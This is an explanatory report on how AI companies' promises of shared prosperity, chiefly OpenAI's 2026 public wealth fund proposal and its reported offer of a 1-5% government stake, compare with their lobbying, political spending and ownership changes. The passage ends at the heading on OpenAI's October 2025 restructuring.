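# AI companies' promises of shared prosperity, compared with their lobbying, political dealings and business conduct

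## What AI companies promise, and how a promise can be checked

AI companies regularly tell the public that AI will make people in general better off, and some also propose ways to share the gains. A *prosperity promise* is either kind of statement, made by an AI company or its leaders. The best-known companies making these promises are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, along with older and larger firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta.

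Government decisions matter a great deal to these companies. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion and moving towards a stock market listing, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by Campaign Legal Center, a US group that wants stricter limits on political money. One way to check a company's promise is to compare it with what the company does when a law, a tax or a contract is at stake. Most of the evidence available to outsiders is American, because US law requires companies, campaigns and lobbyists to file reports. But that evidence has large gaps, and what would count as breaking a promise varies a lot from one promise to another.

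### Four kinds of promise

The loosest kind is a promise of general growth. OpenAI promised massive economic benefit for the entire world when it announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres in the United States, on its website on January 21, 2025. Trade groups use similar language. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025 with Meta, Microsoft and Google among its members, aims to "ignite American economic prosperity", as quoted in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), the consumer group Public Citizen's study of lobbying records. Both statements are hard to prove false because neither includes a number or a date. Even if the economy grows, most of the gain can go to shareholders.

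A promise of jobs and higher wages is more definite. In the same Stargate announcement, OpenAI promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, which someone could in principle count. But a simple count could overstate the benefit, because construction jobs are temporary, some of the workers would have found other work anyway, and a technology that creates jobs in one industry may remove them in another.

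Another promise is a direct share of the wealth, meaning money or ownership that reaches people whatever happens to their wages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that on April 6, 2026, OpenAI published a paper that suggested a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public purposes. The paper also proposed direct dividends to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). On its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says the aim is to "share prosperity" and ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and describes the ideas as exploratory and a starting point for discussion.

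The last kind of promise is to benefit a particular place, usually the town or county that hosts a data centre. On January 13, 2026, Microsoft pledged on its website that its data centres would not push up electricity prices for the people living near them. Promises like this are the easiest to check, because they can be compared with local utility bills and tax receipts.

The first step in checking a press release is to work out which sentences commit the company to anything, since a single release may contain forecasts, proposals and commitments in the same tone. "AI will create growth" is a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong but which the company cannot break. "Governments should set up a fund" is a proposal for someone else to act on. "We will pay for our own power" is a commitment, and an outsider can hold the company to it.

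### Channels of influence, and what each leaves on record

*Lobbying* is paid contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a decision. A US company with its own lobbyists must file quarterly reports once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, a threshold that hardly matters to firms of this size. The reports go to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. Under their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the company must give the specific issues it lobbied on (a bill number alone is not enough), the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, the names of its lobbyists, and a good-faith estimate of what it spent, to the nearest $10,000.

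Companies don't have to disclose which side they took, so a filing can show that a company lobbied on a tax bill without showing whether it wanted the bill passed or defeated. Filings also don't name everyone who lobbies. A person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one contact and spending at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who flies in for one decisive meeting is therefore not listed, although the cost of the trip is included in the total. Under the ordinary method of counting, the total also excludes the fees for placing advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. Companies may instead use the tax code's definitions, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public, so two companies' totals may not measure the same thing.

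Keyword searches of the filings can also miss relevant lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers", and they point out that this would miss a company that wrote "energy infrastructure" instead. They also describe efforts to influence the federal energy regulator through its consultations with industry, which do not appear in lobbying data. Their figures can also overstate AI lobbying, because a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a filing may spend most of the year on something else.

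*Trade associations* lobby on behalf of a whole industry, and their filings name the association as the client. A member company is named only if it contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and also takes an active part in planning or supervising it. In the official guidance's examples, a board seat counts as active participation in a 20-member association that exists largely to lobby, but not in a 1,000-member association whose board merely approves the lobbying budget. A company that files its own reports must include in its total the part of its dues that paid for lobbying, but it reports only the combined figure, so an outsider cannot tell how much went through each association.

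*Super PACs* are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They grew out of court rulings in 2010. They may not give money to candidates or parties, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. This makes them fairly open on paper, and it is why the large sums that AI companies and investors have put into them for the 2026 elections are on record. But the original source of the money can stay hidden when a donor is itself an organisation with secret backers. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money 'security blanket'* (2026) reported that campaign finance records for 2025 show untraceable money flowing into federal political committees.

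Such money comes from *dark money groups*, politically active nonprofits that need not publish their donors. Many are "social welfare organisations", known as 501(c)(4)s after their paragraph in the tax code. *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Chung, 2026) sets out how these differ from charities. A charity may not campaign in elections, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of what it does. Social welfare organisations are free of those restrictions, but their donors generally get no tax deduction. A group that wants both political freedom and tax-deductible donations often sets up one of each. Chung (2023) testified to Congress that social welfare organisations do not have to give donors' names even to the tax authority, the IRS. That rule dates from May 2020 and also covers trade associations, according to the legal blog Inside Political Law. The groups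 do have to report their political activity and any related organisations in their annual return. So outsiders can often find out that a group spent money on politics, and which organisations it is related to, without learning who funded it.

*Gifts to a president* come in two forms with different rules. Companies may give any amount to an inauguration, the ceremony and festivities at the start of a term. Under the rules in the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*, the organising committee must publicly disclose the name of every donor of $200 or more, and the amount given, by the 90th day after the ceremony.

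Donations to Donald Trump's White House ballroom are much harder to check. They go to a charity, the Trust for the National Mall, which does not have to name its donors. The White House published a list of donors without amounts and let others stay anonymous, according to *White House ballroom donations should be disclosed on lobbying disclosure reports*, an analysis by the Washington ethics watchdog CREW. Campaign finance limits do not apply. In October 2026, the public learned what Microsoft and Amazon had committed from a leak to the *Washington Post*, as Bishop (2026) recounted in *Leaked list shows what Microsoft, Amazon and other tech giants are giving*.

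Lobbying law may already require these companies to disclose gifts to the ballroom project. Firms with lobbyists must report twice a year what they give to any entity that the president "established, financed, maintained, or controlled", or that the president designated. In a complaint to the US Attorney in Washington, Campaign Legal Center (2026) argued that the ballroom plainly qualifies. It counted at least 26 employers of lobbyists that had not reported a gift and one company that had. A knowing failure to report can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, though CREW notes that punishment is rare. The watchdogs' reading seems the more natural one given how closely Trump has run the project, but it is open to dispute. The official guidance indicates that a gift that merely follows an official's request is not necessarily reportable unless the official plays "some further role", which it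 does not define.

*Funded research* is the least regulated channel. To accompany its April paper, OpenAI offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for work that builds on its policy ideas. It also invited people to challenge those ideas. The cost of a study counts as lobbying if a company commissions it to use in meetings with officials, but a grant for work aimed at the public or other scholars does not. Think tanks and universities that are public charities report their substantial donors to the IRS, which does not make the names public; only private foundations' donors are open to inspection. Otherwise, readers depend on what the researchers declare. This does not make the research wrong, but a favourable study is weaker evidence if nobody can see who paid for it.

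### Three relations between promise and conduct

Once there is a promise on one side and an act on the other, they can stand in three relations.

**Conduct works against the promise** when achieving what the company wants would make the promised benefit smaller or less likely. A clear example is a company that calls for a dividend funded by a tax on AI profits, then lobbies to defeat such a tax.

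**Conduct leaves the promise without money or legal force** when the company does nothing to block the benefit but nobody has to deliver it. The promise has no budget, contract or charter clause behind it, and the company isn't pushing a bill to enact it. Nearly every proposal starts out this way, so this is a weak criticism of one that is a few weeks old. It becomes more serious as the months pass and the company has chances to act.

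**Conduct matches the promise** when the company spends money, accepts a binding duty or uses its political influence to further what it promised.

The relation is between one promise and one act, so a company can easily stand in all three relations at once. It also depends on how specific the promise is. Suppose a company lobbies against a rule that would slow the building of data centres. If it promised general growth, the lobbying arguably matches the promise, since the company can seriously argue that faster building means more growth. If it promised a particular county clean water and steady electricity prices, and the rule would have protected those, the lobbying works against the promise. Vague promises are safer for the company partly because so little conduct contradicts them.

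### Whose act is it?

A donation that an executive makes from personal funds is not an act of the company, but totals for "the AI industry" often ignore this distinction. Campaign Legal Center's case study adds together money from OpenAI and Anthropic and money from individuals, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That is reasonable for estimating how much influence the industry's money can buy, but not for judging whether OpenAI has kept its word, because OpenAI's promise does not bind how Brockman spends his own money, let alone how an outside investor does.

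The lobbying rules sensibly attribute an act to a company based on whose money was used and in what capacity the person acted. If a lobbyist makes a reportable payment and the employer reimburses it, the employer reports the payment as its own. The chief executive's trip to Washington counts as company lobbying because the chief executive is there on the company's business. Sometimes the record leaves the attribution unclear. Six of the 26 names on Campaign Legal Center's list carry a note that individuals connected to the firm, possibly its lobbyists, were the likely donors. The complaint as a whole is also a critic's allegation, and should be kept separate from acts that a company has acknowledged or reported.

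Personal donations can still be informative. A company's leaders set its strategy and know better than outsiders which policies would help it. If a founder funds efforts to defeat politicians who favour a measure the company has praised, that is a reason to look harder at the company's own conduct. It is weak evidence, because people also give out of friendship, ideology or an interest in another business they own.

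### Why a gap does not prove bad faith

Even when an act is clearly the company's own and clearly works against the promise, the promise may not have been a lie. A company may want the goal but think a particular bill is a bad way to reach it. The staff who wrote the promise may have little say over the lobbyists. An association may have taken a position that some of its members dislike. Companies may also donate because they are afraid not to. Bishop's report on the ballroom list mentions worries both that firms felt pressured and that they were buying influence. According to Campaign Legal Center's complaint, Microsoft told Congress that a fundraiser had approached it about a donation, which is consistent with either explanation.

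Missing paperwork is just as ambiguous. Campaign for Accountability's *Watchdog Calls on Congress to Clarify Lobbying Disclosure Rules*, which requested clearer guidance on gifts to Trump-linked organisations, described the patchy filings as a sign of "widespread confusion — or willful noncompliance". Readers cannot tell which from the filings alone. In several of the channels above, the law allows a company to disclose nothing.

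The effects of a company's conduct matter as well as its motives. If a company helps to defeat a tax that would have funded a public dividend, people go without the dividend whether the company was cynical or merely disliked the drafting. Conduct that matches a promise is also weak evidence of sincerity when the company gives up almost nothing, as with a small grant or a friendly statement about a bill that has no chance of passing. Tests of sincerity therefore rely on acts that would have required more sacrifice than an insincere company would accept.

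## OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 but committed no money to it. By July the press was reporting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered the US government up to 5% of the company to start one. The offer would be worth surprisingly little in dollars per person.

### The April paper

OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its relations with governments, wrote the 13-page *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). The team was planning for superintelligence, AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Altman compared the paper's ideas to the New Deal, the American economic and social reforms of the 1930s.

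OpenAI describes the fund in one paragraph, which Gardels reprinted in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, a favourable essay in Noema magazine. Every citizen would get a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The fund could buy diversified, long-term assets, including both AI companies and firms that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI wrote only that governments and the AI industry should jointly work out "how to best seed the Fund", without naming a source of money.

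This is a large omission, because a fund without a legal claim on a stream of income is mostly a plan for spending money that nobody has agreed to provide. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical essay published the same day, points to two funds that have such a claim: Norway's, where oil is taxed at about 78%, and Alaska's, which receives 25% of mineral royalties under the state constitution.

OpenAI also suggests moving taxation from labour to capital. It reasons that AI may shift income from wages to corporate profits and capital gains, which would shrink the tax base behind programmes such as Social Security, the US public pension. Governments could respond with higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income or on sustained returns from AI. They could also explore taxes on automated labour, often called robot taxes. To balance these taxes, firms that keep and retrain their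 workers would get incentives modelled on research tax credits.

OpenAI lists taxes that policymakers "could" raise, without choosing one or naming a rate. That wording is much weaker than Angelo's (2026) claim, in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, that "Sam Altman wants Washington to tax AI's winners".

Under the four-day week proposal, governments would give employers and unions incentives to test a 32-hour week at full pay while keeping output constant. Employers could then make the shorter week permanent, bank the saved hours as paid leave, or combine the two. Producing a 40-hour week's output in 32 hours requires 25% more output per hour, so the idea only works where AI has already raised productivity by about that much.

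OpenAI wants governments to track harm to workers as it happens, using measures such as unemployment rates and job losses in particular regions or industries. Extra help for people who lose work would start automatically once those measures crossed a threshold. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* gives larger unemployment benefits as one example. With automatic triggers, Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis, but OpenAI doesn't set the thresholds or say where the money would come from.

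The energy proposals are the closest to OpenAI's own needs. OpenAI wants public-private partnerships to finance the power infrastructure AI needs, helped by investment credits, subsidies or public equity stakes. It also wants a narrow federal power to speed up transmission lines between regions. In return, data centres should "pay their own way" so that households don't subsidise them. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* by Nemitz (2026), a law professor and former European Commission official, is one of the harshest critiques of OpenAI's paper, but it calls that part reasonable and welcome.

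The policy paper's proposals don't bind anyone yet. The table shows who would have to act if governments adopted each one, and how it would affect OpenAI. It also includes a proposed "right to AI", under which governments would treat access to AI much as they once treated literacy or electricity.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What OpenAI says it would pay or do | Likely effect on OpenAI's business |
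|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Government, and AI companies if they help to fill it | Nothing specific | A cost if the companies pay; possibly political goodwill |
| Higher taxes on capital | Congress | Nothing beyond what the law would require | A cost to its investors, and to the company once it makes profits |
| Taxes on automated labour | Congress | Nothing beyond what the law would require | A cost, since replacing labour with its products would become dearer |
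| Four-day-week trials | Employers and unions, with public incentives | No trial of its own | Small |
| Automatic safety net | Government | Nothing specific | Little direct cost; may soften opposition to AI |
| Right to AI | Government, with possible subsidies | Nothing specific | A gain: more users, some at public expense |
| Grid expansion | Government and private partners | Data centres should cover their own energy costs | A gain: faster and cheaper access to power |

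The proposals in the last two rows would bring OpenAI customers and electricity, and they deserve the same suspicion as any company's request for subsidies. But the list also includes a tax on automated labour, which would weaken one of the main reasons businesses buy AI. A company that only wanted favours could have left that tax out, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole list as self-serving.

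### What OpenAI committed itself to

In its April announcement, OpenAI itself committed to collecting feedback through an email address, funding research, and holding discussions at a new office in Washington.

OpenAI kept its promise about research. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on August 17, announced grants to 14 projects. They would share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits, which pay for access to OpenAI's models from other software. The cash averages about $71,000 per project, within the $100,000 ceiling OpenAI set in April. The April announcement also mentioned fellowships, but all 14 awards went to projects led by organisations.

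OpenAI reported on June 9, when it closed the email inbox, that more than 400 people and organisations had responded to its call for ideas. By that count, roughly one in thirty received money, but the rate is approximate because the grant portal stayed open until June 28.

OpenAI's grant terms allowed for criticism, since applicants had to name the proposal that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge" (OpenAI, *Industrial Policy Grants*, 2026). The winners don't look like a hand-picked group of allies, since they span the political spectrum, as Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. For example, the conservative American Enterprise Institute is working with the liberal Urban Institute on AI's disruption of the workforce.

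Several of the projects deal directly with who gets the money from AI. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, will assess options for taxing an economy in which less income comes from wages. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare forms of shared ownership, including social wealth funds. The Centre for European Policy Studies will examine how gains from AI divide between workers, firms and regions. Others have little to do with sharing wealth, such as a test of AI for organising patients' records in Brazil and a study of how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government. One grant, which closely fits OpenAI's commercial interests, is for the Abundance Institute to compare how US states can expand power generation and transmission for data centres. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027.

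The sums are tiny for OpenAI. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* puts its revenue at $25 billion a year, which works out to $1 million about every 21 minutes. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value because it only has to supply the computing. The grants match the promise, but they provide very little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a serious cost.

OpenAI may well hold useful discussions at its Washington office, but the office is harder to count as a contribution to public debate because OpenAI had already been planning it for other reasons. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, described the plan in July 2025, nine months before the paper. The office, called the Workshop, would be a base for OpenAI's policy work and a showroom for its products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Albergotti that the company's technology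 was "our best lobbyist". In May 2026, Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom for Power Brokers* (2026) described an area where lawmakers and agency officials could try the products.

OpenAI's explanation for committing so little is that the ideas are early and that democratic institutions should choose among them. In August it wrote that technology companies should not make these choices alone. This is a good reason for OpenAI not to set tax rates, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't say what it would contribute itself or try a four-day week with its own staff. According to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, the company had declared a "code red" in December 2025 to speed up development.

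### The offer of up to 5%

The biggest gap in the April paper began to close in June and July 2026, when Altman took the idea of a public stake in AI companies to the Trump administration and to Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The trade press covered the report on July 2, including Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*.

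OpenAI proposed giving the US government a stake of 1 to 5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. The talks with White House officials had lasted more than a year, according to the same report.

If that is right, the talks began before the April paper, in which OpenAI left the question of funding open. Critics who assumed that OpenAI had no intention of paying were probably too harsh. But OpenAI was asking the public for ideas about a fund while privately discussing a much more concrete version with the government. People who wrote to the feedback address would have had more to say if they had known about that version.

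Altman also wanted other companies to match the gift. The Fulcrum calculated that 5% stakes in OpenAI and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would together be worth around $800 billion. OpenAI's stake would make up about a twentieth of that, so most of the fund's value would come from its rivals and suppliers.

Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would be ten times as large as the proposed gift, and companies would have to pay it. A donor can choose the amount, timing and conditions of a gift, and can withdraw the offer if relations worsen.

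Altman once supported a compulsory version. Gardels quotes his proposal to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares to a public fund. Two years of that tax would give the fund about as much of each company as the whole 5% gift. After ten years, a fund that kept its shares would own roughly 22% of every company covered. The 2026 offer is therefore a considerable retreat from that proposal, although it has the advantage of not requiring Congress to pass a new tax.

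The idea of a public fund had a lot of political support by the summer. The Fulcrum listed Donald Trump, Vice President J.D. Vance, California governor Gavin Newsom and Sanders among those promoting versions of one. In February 2025, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a US sovereign wealth fund, a fund owned by the state. The government had also become a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Trump later said of that deal that he "should have asked for more", according to *The State Buys In*, an analysis for investors by Universal Asset Owners.

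The July reports describe talks, and major steps remain before any payment. OpenAI's board would have to approve the shares. Someone would have to decide which public body holds them and on what terms. Congress would very likely have to pass a law before the fund could send money to citizens, because the president cannot spend public money without one. OpenAI did not mention the stake when it announced its grants on August 17.

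### What each person would get

The value of the gift depends on what OpenAI is worth. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* put the company at $852 billion in April. By September it was worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's case study. The table divides different stakes among 340 million people, roughly the US population. The last column assumes the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, a common rule of thumb for funds meant to last.

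| Stake | Value | Each person's share | Each person's yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,250 | $50 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $500 billion | $1,470 | $59 |
| 5% of OpenAI and the other large companies | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 |

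The offer that made headlines would pay each person about $5 or $6 a year, while Alaska's fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Even Sanders's tax, applied to OpenAI alone, would pay each person only about a dollar a week. A bigger payment would require including many companies. A 50% tax on everything in The Fulcrum's calculation would give each person a share worth about $23,500 and a yearly payment of about $940. Those figures are too high, though, because investors would mark down the shares of any company facing such a tax.

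The payments would rise if OpenAI grew, but for a 5% stake to pay every American $1,000 a year at the same 4% rate, OpenAI would need to be worth about $170 trillion, some 200 times the April figure. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a short critical essay, argues that the stake is either based on hype or too small to cover the damage that AI does. The arithmetic supports this for a stake in one company. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the payment would be about $50 a year, which would be little help to someone who had lost a job.

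The payments would also be hard to make at first. Companies usually pay dividends out of profits, and OpenAI has been losing money because it spends heavily on computing. Without dividends, a fund that owned 5% of OpenAI and wanted to pay out 4% of its holdings a year would have to sell about $1.7 billion of shares annually, and there is no open market for them while the company remains private. The valuation reflects the price that some investors paid for a small part of the company, so a fund selling many shares might get less.

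Fortune (2026), in an article on Sanders's plan, raises the possibility that AI companies turn out to be unprofitable and their share prices fall. The public wouldn't lose any money of its own, because the shares would be free. But payments would shrink, possibly in a recession caused by the collapse of the AI boom, when people needed them most. The design in OpenAI's April paper is better on this point because the fund would hold diversified assets across the economy. A fund that starts with a block of OpenAI shares would have to sell them to diversify.

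Fortune also points out that owning shares in AI companies doesn't make those companies pay for the disruption they cause. Everyone would get the same $5, whether AI had doubled their income or ended their career. OpenAI's proposed safety net is aimed at people who lose work, but the 5% offer would fund it only if the government chose to use the money that way.

### Votes, dilution and conflicts of interest

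OpenAI could give shares to a fund without spending any cash, by creating new ones. If the company had 100 shares, it could give the fund a 5% stake by creating a little over five more. An investor with 10 shares would then own 9.5% of the company instead of 10%. This dilution would shrink every existing owner's stake by the same proportion, including that of OpenAI's own nonprofit, so part of the gift would come from an organisation that is already supposed to serve the public. Under a 50% tax paid in the same way, OpenAI would create one new share for every existing one, and each owner's percentage would halve.

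Dilution could later reduce the public's stake too. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged company, the fund's 5% would become 4%. The fund would have a smaller claim on future growth, though its stake would not necessarily be worth less, because the company would have the new investors' cash. A contract could protect the public's percentage, but other existing shareholders would then bear more of the dilution.

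Giving the fund voting shares and giving it non-voting shares both have drawbacks. If the shares carry votes, whoever controls the fund gains influence over a company whose chatbot a billion people use, and a president might be tempted to use that influence. If they don't, the public owns part of OpenAI but has no say over decisions that affect people's jobs. In the Intel deal, the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, which limits political interference but does little to hold managers to account. A 5% holder could rarely decide a vote, so voting rights would matter much more if the fund held 50%.

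Giving up the votes doesn't solve the conflict of interest that Abdullahi raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). The government writes the rules for AI companies, enforces them and buys the products. If it also owns shares, every strict rule costs it money. A regulation that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the fund about $4.3 billion. That is less than $13 per citizen, which is well worth it if the rule prevents serious harm, but officials who run the fund or take credit for its payments would see the whole loss. The stake also raises a problem of fairness to competitors, because a government that owns shares in OpenAI but not in a smaller rival has a reason to prefer OpenAI.

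Independent trustees and a rule requiring the fund to diversify quickly would both help. Norway avoids much of the problem by investing its fund only abroad, so the government doesn't regulate the companies it owns shares in. The United States can't do this and still give its citizens a share of American AI companies.

The offer may not show that OpenAI is sincere, because a company that cared only about profit might also make it. A gift worth $42.6 billion would be a real sacrifice, tens of thousands of times larger than the research grants, but OpenAI may expect something in return. Universal Asset Owners quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that the aim was to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback". The existing owners would keep 95% of the company, so they would break even if the deal raised OpenAI's value by about 5.3%. Friendlier regulation,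 government contracts or greater confidence among investors could plausibly do that. Universal Asset Owners suggests that a public stake could itself help to justify the high valuations of AI companies.

### What critics and supporters said

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the ideas in the April paper were fundamental changes to society that would not happen without a great deal of political work. On that reading, Leicht concluded, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that OpenAI could talk about grand reforms while avoiding rules now.

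"Nihilism" is too strong a word for the paper as a whole, which includes proposals for audits of AI systems, incident reports and limits on how governments use AI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has often clashed with OpenAI, told Goldman that these were good ideas and that the paper was a real improvement on the company's earlier ones. Leicht's complaint is much more justified for the fund and the taxes, which would require legislation from Congress. In April OpenAI promised research and discussion but no political effort to get a law passed.

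Calvin had similar doubts and pointed to Leading the Future, a super PAC whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group had opposed Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored an AI safety law. Calvin hoped OpenAI would stop attacking people who supported the policies in its paper. Brockman's donations are personal, though Goldman also reports that Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, is considered a force behind the group.

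*OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. The bill included outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and OpenAI's paper proposes something similar to all three. Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to a state making these rules, or to the details. Even so, the comparison shows that OpenAI's support for an idea in general doesn't predict its support for a bill. SB 1047 was about safety and would not have paid anyone a dividend, so OpenAI's opposition to it isn't evidence that the company opposes sharing wealth.

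Nemitz makes a broader and less careful version of the argument. One of the main examples is a secrecy rule for data centres in EU law, which Microsoft and a trade group sought. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, but its lobbying is not OpenAI's conduct. Nemitz also suspects that OpenAI wants strict controls on the most powerful models because only large companies could comply with them. That is possible, but the controls would apply to OpenAI first, and OpenAI's paper would place few restrictions on smaller developers with less powerful systems.

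Nemitz's criticism of the fund itself is better supported. OpenAI presented the fund as a voluntary collaboration, and companies would have no obligation to contribute. The July offer gave a possible figure for the contribution but didn't make it mandatory. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* uses history to make the same objection. It argues that workers won the New Deal reforms through decades of strikes and political organising, often against violent resistance from employers, so it is odd for a company to invoke them while offering workshops and credits. The essay goes too far when it claims that OpenAI's paper proposes no means of achieving its goals, such as new taxes. The paper lists new taxes as options, though OpenAI doesn't promise to support any of them.

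Salvaggio objects that the fund would enrol every citizen in "a generative AI mutual fund" and tie social programmes to the industry's success. The fund proposed in the April text is somewhat better than that, because it could invest well beyond AI companies. But a fund built from donated AI shares would fit Salvaggio's description almost exactly, so the criticism has become stronger since it was made.

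People who found value in the paper generally praised OpenAI for raising the subject. Gardels called the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything from policymakers so far, but warned readers to be wary of the company's self-interest. The case for the fund in Gardels's essay is that if machines do more of the work, the income goes to whoever owns them, and the richest 10% of Americans already own 93% of shares. This is a serious argument for a public fund, and probably the best one, but it supports a much bigger fund than 5% of one company could provide.

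Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, agreed with OpenAI that US institutions were falling behind but told Goldman that little in the paper was new. She had heard the same themes at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. She thought the ideas were right and that the difficulty lay in building "real mechanisms to achieve them". OpenAI's fund also had a forerunner in the "AI Horizon Fund", a plan published in 2025 by the office of Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona. Kelly's fund would use revenue from the AI industry to pay for worker training and for energy and water infrastructure. He did not propose cheques for citizens, but he did say who should pay, which OpenAI avoided.

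Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously as a way of setting the agenda, because most governments still treat AI as a technology problem rather than a change in the structure of the economy. But she also told Goldman that OpenAI had more at stake in the outcome than anyone else, and that the conversation should not end with the company that started it. Her warning looks well founded, because OpenAI invited everyone in April to discuss how to fill the fund, but the 5% figure came out of private talks between the company and the White House over the summer.

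Leicht suggested that the AI industry put its political money and lobbying skills behind this agenda. OpenAI could do that on its own by publishing draft legislation for the fund, with its own contribution written in, and sending its lobbyists to argue for it. Its quarterly lobbying reports would then have to list the issue, and the public draft would show OpenAI's position.

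## OpenAI's change from capped profits to a conventional share structure

OpenAI had a plan for sharing its wealth seven years before it suggested a public wealth fund. In 2019 it capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap would go to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit all of humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake in the company instead. The stake made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, but the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received under the cap if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped.

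### The capped-profit design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit agreed in advance, and any returns above that limit belonged to the nonprofit.

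OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. The table extends the example to other outcomes.

| Return on a $10 million investment | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | 0% |
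| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | 90% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion | 99% |

Under the profit cap, the nonprofit would get none of the profits from an ordinary success but almost all of them from an enormous one, which was what OpenAI was aiming for. The company wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

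Later investors had different caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI negotiated each one with the investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". At a six-times cap, for example, a $1 billion investment could earn at most $6 billion. Fortune reported in 2019 that OpenAI had declined to disclose the cap for Microsoft, its largest backer. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-times cap over time.

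The 2019 design included safeguards against self-dealing. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter, a published statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI promised permanent commitment only to its mission, not to the caps, and warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

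### What changed in October 2025

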